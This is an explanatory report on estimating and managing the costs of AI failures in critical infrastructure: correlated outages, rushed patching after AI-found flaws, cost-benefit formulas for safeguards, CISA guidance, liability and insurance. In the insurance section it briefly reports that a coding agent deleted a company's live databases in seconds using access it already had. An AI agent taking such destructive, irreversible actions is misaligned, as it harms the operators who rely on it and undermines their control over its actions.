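Specialists also disagree about how much AI adds to the risk of joint failures. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that concerns catastrophe modellers, although it will probably make cyber events more frequent and severe, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. A rival broker, Gallagher Re, warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries at once and that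 such losses are hard to model with existing methods, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. For the calculation, Guy Carpenter's view mainly implies a higher trigger rate and a higher cost per event, while Gallagher Re's also implies that more systems fail together.

Past insurance claims cannot yet show whether the estimate is right. Allianz expects its early AI cases, which include allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and shareholder lawsuits, to cost the whole insurance industry around $100 million, according to IT-Online. It also warns that insurers may record AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits centred on intellectual property, so these records are of little help in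 estimating the cost of a blackout. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists catastrophe modelling among eight parts of an AI insurance system that the industry still has to build.

Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites industry assessments of $5 billion to $15 billion for the cost of a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, probably Cloudflare. These assessments differ by a factor of three even though the outage has already happened, so an estimate for a future AI failure should have a range at least that wide.

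## Using the estimate to decide what to fix, limit or insure

Even a rough estimate can be enough to make a decision, because an operator only needs to know whether a measure saves more than it costs. If a $10,000 repair appears to save $100,000 a year, the repair would still be worth making if the estimated saving were three times too high. Further spending on a measure is worthwhile as long as each step lowers the expected cost of failures by more than the step costs.

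### When to stop spending

In the ten-utility example, operators miss half of the AI system's failures, and the expected cost is $240,000 a year for each utility. Suppose a utility can hold practice days at $30,000 each, with these invented results:

| Practice days a year | Share of failures missed | Expected cost per year | Saved by the last day added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $240,000 | – |
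| 1 | 30% | $144,000 | $96,000 |
| 2 | 20% | $96,000 | $48,000 |
| 3 | 15% | $72,000 | $24,000 |

The utility should stop at two days, because the third costs $30,000 and saves $24,000. An analyst who looked only at the totals would wrongly approve the third day, since three days save $168,000 and cost $90,000.

The savings from better checking and faster recovery overlap, so the analyst also has to compare combinations of measures. Suppose checking costs $60,000 a year and recovery costs $50,000. After those costs, society gains $132,000 a year from checking alone, $110,000 from recovery alone and $114,000 from both, so checking alone is the best of the three options.

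The rule also helps when nobody knows the exact probability. Suppose a national programme costs $2 million a year and would halve the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe. It pays for itself if that chance is above one in 25,000 a year. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold. The federal assessments that GAO reviewed gave no probabilities, so an agency cannot use them to apply the rule.

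### When somebody else bears the loss

An operator that counts only its own losses when applying the rule will often spend too little. If a utility bears a tenth of the loss from a failure, better checking saves it $19,200 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $60,000 on it. The checking would pay for itself only if the utility bore at least 31% of the loss.

Two outages in November 2026 show how widely such losses can spread. JPMorgan Chase's systems slowed on 16 November. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* reports that customers of Bank of America and Citigroup may have had delays in dealing with Chase, even though their own banks were working. Four days earlier, Microsoft 365 had failed for almost 24 hours. According to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), British hospitals cancelled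 some operations, and Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Divided among about 430 million users, that is an average of roughly $16 each, which is too little for most of them to sue over.

### Three accounts of the November outages

Removing latent faults has its own cost, because a repair can stop a working system. Many people blamed hurried repairs for the outages in November. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* lists seven between the 12th and the 17th. The explanations from private briefings, public testimony and the organisations themselves do not fully agree.

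The Washington Sun reported the private account, citing three people familiar with closed-door briefings to Congress. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* relays the Sun's report that bank executives and National Security Agency (NSA) officials blamed the outages on attempts to fix vulnerabilities found by AI. An unnamed congressional source added that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle. VandeHei and Allen summarise the Sun's report more cautiously, saying that rushed patches contributed to some of the outages.

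The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, publicly told a House committee on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. He also said the rate of patching was increasing, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). His testimony is compatible with the private account, because patching is a kind of maintenance and several organisations could each have broken their own systems under the same pressure.

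The organisations' own explanations support the patching account to different degrees. The support is strongest for the NSA, whose classified network failed on 17 November. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance, but Clayton said that some systems had not restarted after a patch for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped to find the two flaws. On 21 October, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) had told organisations to patch the flaws immediately or take the affected systems offline.

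JPMorgan blamed a software bug and called the outage isolated. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced it to a software release from that morning, but does not say whether the release contained security fixes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent implied that it did when an interviewer asked about the bank outages and he talked about banks patching their systems, giving JPMorgan as his example (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). The FAA ground stop had a different cause, a router installation.

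Microsoft's failure came from a repair that was apparently not hurried. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that a July fix to the servers that direct network traffic introduced a latent defect. Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests had mostly used weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. On 12 November, extra traffic from Teams arrived while nearly 14% of the servers were out of service. Servers began to stall, their traffic moved to the others, and in less than two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

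An analyst can therefore use the NSA outage as a precedent for the cost of urgent patching, and Microsoft's as a precedent for a repair that adds a latent fault. No one has confirmed that AI-driven patching caused all seven outages, so the evidence doesn't support counting them all toward its cost.

### Over a thousand fixes in a month

The pressure to patch was real, as Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys reported by Khaleej Times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) gives the total as 1,235, while Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 1,093. The difference of 142 matches the number of flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser listed in *微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞* (2026),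 from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so Krebs on Security probably left those out.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers disclose. The security company VulnCheck counted about 100,000 disclosures across all software in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. Krebs on Security reports that CISA's list of exploited flaws has 217 entries from about 95,000 disclosures, or 0.2%. Both percentages may rise as attackers start using the newer flaws, and would probably be higher if nobody installed patches.

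Most fixes will therefore never stop an attack, but each one can cause a failure. If one fix in 10,000 breaks something important, the chance of at least one such failure is 0.6% in a month with 63 fixes, Microsoft's total for November 2025, and 12% in a month with 1,235.

Security teams often test updates before installing them, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes how October's even larger batch strained those teams. In a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, said that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full testing cycle.

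### Patching now or testing first

Testing a patch reduces the chance that it causes an outage, but the system stays open to attack in the meantime. The expected costs of the two choices are:

patch now = q × B

test first = K + (1 − s) × q × B + p × A

Here q is the chance that an untested patch causes an outage, B is the cost of that outage, K is the cost of the test, and s is the share of bad patches that the test catches. A is the cost of a successful attack, and p is the chance of one during the test.

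In an example with invented figures, a utility has a ten-day test that costs $6,000 and catches 80% of bad patches. An untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million outage, and a successful attack would cost $50 million.

patch now = 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000

test first = $6,000 + $4,000 + p × $50,000,000

The two are equal when p is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If the chance of an attack during the test is lower than that, the utility should test first.

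For a flaw with no known attacks, the analyst could start from the 1.4% of flaws that attackers eventually use. If attackers who used it would have a 1% chance of succeeding against this utility within the ten days, p is 0.014% and the expected cost of an attack is $7,000. Testing first then costs $17,000 in total, slightly less than patching now. If attackers are already using the flaw, p is 1% and the expected cost is $500,000, so the utility should patch immediately. Each day of testing would add $50,000, so testing first would make sense only if a test of about five hours or less could still catch most bad patches.

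The first result is close enough that small changes could reverse it. If attackers become twice as likely to succeed, testing first costs $24,000 and patching now is cheaper. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that attackers were using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before operators could patch them. But testing first is cheaper if a bad patch would stop a control system and cost $16 million. In that case, testing first costs $45,000 and patching now costs $160,000.

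A starting point of 1.4% is probably too low for a flaw in a remote access tool, an IT management tool or a device at the edge of a network. Krebs on Security quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti as saying that these products account for 44% of this year's exploited flaws.

An operator can also make waiting safer by isolating the vulnerable system. If the utility disconnects it from the internet during the test and this cuts the risk of attack by 99%, the $500,000 falls to $5,000. Testing first then costs $15,000, and isolation is worthwhile if the lost service costs less than another $5,000. In a commentary for POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy recommends using firewalls and dividing the network into separate parts when no patch exists.

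The operator's interests can distort this choice in either direction. If a bank would pay for a data theft itself but its customers would bear most of the losses from an outage, the bank has a reason to patch too hastily. Customers lose less if they can prepare. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies warn customers before large patches, but said the government was not pressing companies to do so, according to The Vanguard USA.

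The analyst should assume a higher q and a lower s for a fix that retrains a learned model than for a patch to ordinary code.

### Comparing the other safeguards

Each of the other safeguards changes a different part of the formula. The ten-utility example gives rough values for them:

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | C, because fewer systems fail together | A bad update costs $16 million at one utility, not $480 million at ten |
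| Manual fallback and override | m, the share of failures missed | $192,000 a year per utility if m falls from 0.5 to 0.1 |
| Varied suppliers | C, because neighbours can still help | At most $160,000 a year per utility if recovery takes two hours, not six |
| Limits on direct control | C, because the AI system can do less damage | $180,000 a year per utility if it can affect only a quarter of the load |
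| Incident reporting | r, because a fault causes fewer failures before its repair | One fault costs $1.6 million in total, not $16 million |

Staged rollout works well for faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers almost at once, so a trial on a few machines would have exposed it. But if a single utility triggers a fault once in 100 years, a month's trial there has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it. Microsoft's July fix passed a staged rollout because the conditions that triggered the defect did not occur until November. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the company now plans smaller failure zones, which would limit the damage from a fault that the next rollout misses.

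Reversing an update can also fail. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly undo a change from months earlier. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers that came back, and they stalled again. An operator that counts on switching back to an older model should practise the switch under full load.

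Manual work keeps a service going, but more slowly, and the estimate should include that delay as the cost of a caught failure. Phillips reports that Delta used "manual workarounds" in Atlanta on 22 November when its automated weight and balance calculations had a problem. Flights still left, with delays. Some British hospital staff used paper records during the Microsoft outage.

A second supplier helps only if it has enough spare capacity for the extra work. Microsoft keeps two separately designed gateway systems so that services can move between them, and Teams' move from one to the other added load before the outage. If two systems each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other has to carry 120%. Each therefore has to stay below 50%, which leaves at least half the total capacity idle in normal use. The estimated cost of using different suppliers should include this spare capacity.

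Limiting direct control also has a cost, because it removes some of the benefit of using AI. Suppose an AI system that could disconnect 400 megawatts may now disconnect only 100 without an engineer's approval. The expected cost of failures falls from $240,000 to $60,000 a year. The limit is worthwhile if slower responses cost the utility less than $180,000 a year. The utility could check this by replaying past emergencies.

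Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of the five. In the base case, engineers catch nine failures in ten, and the supplier may hear only about the one they miss. If the supplier corrects the fault after the first uncaught failure, the fault costs society $16 million. If engineers report every failure and the supplier corrects the fault after the first one, caught or not, the expected cost falls to $1.6 million. This requires the supplier to act on a report of a failure that did no harm.

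### The December 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers many of the same safeguards. CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber agency and partners from the United States and five other countries. It advises operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it, set up ways to govern and test it, and build in oversight and a way for it to fail safely.

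CISA and its partners advise operators to consider first whether an established tool would do the job. Estimating the expected cost already requires this comparison with the old system. CISA and its partners also warn that staff may lose manual skills. The training they recommend lowers m by teaching staff to check the AI system against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

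The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies describe older kinds of predictive model as more typical near the equipment, and language models as more typical in business networks.

The guidance lists the effects of each risk and ways to reduce it, but gives no probabilities or costs, so operators have to supply their own. In its worked example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example covers the risk of replacing equipment too early but not the risk of missing a failure, which could cost far more, as it would for a hospital that relied on the generator in a storm.

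### Who is liable

Liability can correct an operator's incentives by making the operator pay for other people's losses. The utility that bears a tenth of the loss would buy better checking if courts or regulators raised its share to a third. Liability can also correct the incentives of a supplier, which is often better placed to find a fault in its model than any of its customers.

Contracts may cap what the supplier owes, and a customer has to show that the AI system caused the loss. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that companies are also still working out who is liable when AI agents, which act on their own after an instruction, cause a loss.

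### What insurance can do

Insurance transfers a loss to the insurer without reducing it, so a utility following the spending rule alone would usually not buy it. Suppose a utility would lose $4.8 million in a joint failure that happens on average once in 200 years. Its expected loss is $24,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $40,000 a year to cover that loss plus its own expenses and risk. The policy would then cost the utility $16,000 a year more than it returns on average. Buying it may still be sensible if the utility could not survive a $4.8 million loss. Insurance reduces the expected cost to society only if the insurer also persuades the utility to be safer, for example by charging less when staff practise the manual fallback.

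Insurance coverage for AI failures is uneven. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One form, CG 40 47, excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. A demand forecast may fall outside such an exclusion because it predicts a number rather than generating text or images, but aicentral's *The coverage gap* interprets the definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed wider wording that would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

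Many cyber insurers have added cover for AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that the limits can be low, such as $500,000 for an AI claim under a $5 million policy. Cyber policies also tend to be written for attacks by an intruder, and a latent failure may not involve one. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases in nine seconds, using access it already had. An operator's cyber policy might not cover a similar loss.

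Most insurers say nothing about AI in their policies, according to RAND's study of their filings, summarised in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). The insurer AXA XL has named four kinds of AI loss, including an outage at a critical AI provider, and says each involves different policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL does not say which policies.

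Insurers are most afraid of many claims at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 connected claims from an error by one AI provider. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, $130 million would be enough in almost every year. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, all 10,000 arrive together in one year in 100, and the insurer needs $10 billion that year. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. An operator that shares a model with other operators should check for such an exclusion before relying on insurance to cover its worst case.

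### Whether AI lowers or raises the total

Optimists think AI tools will find latent faults before attackers exploit them or storms expose them, and that the disruption will pass. Bessent expressed this view when he compared the JPMorgan outage to a vaccine. In the patching example, early discovery is valuable because an attack costs 25 times as much as a bad patch.

Others expect flaws to be found faster than they can be fixed. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said in 2025 that many systems are outdated or unsupported, or have too few people to patch them, according to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*. Simonovich expects suppliers to stop supporting many older versions, leaving operators with known flaws and no patches. A previously unknown flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers know of it and the operator cannot remove it. AI systems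 also have their own faults, which are harder to find than flaws in ordinary code.

Whether repairs are worth their cost depends partly on how long the faults stay removed. Suppose a sector spends $160 million on two years of hurried repairs and the outages they cause, and this saves $50 million in the following year. If the saving stays at $50 million a year, the sector recovers its money in a little over three years. But new software brings new faults, which reduce the saving. If it shrinks by 30% each year, the total saving over all future years is $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million, barely more than the cost. If it shrinks by 40% a year, the total is $125 million and the sector never recovers what it spent.

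The total cost has probably risen in the short term, because operators are paying for repairs now and most of the benefit comes later. One sign of lasting improvement would be that equally thorough searches of the same products find fewer flaws. Microsoft's monthly count rose from 206 in June to 622 in July and 1,411 in October, then fell to 1,235 in November. One lower month is too little evidence that hidden flaws are running out.
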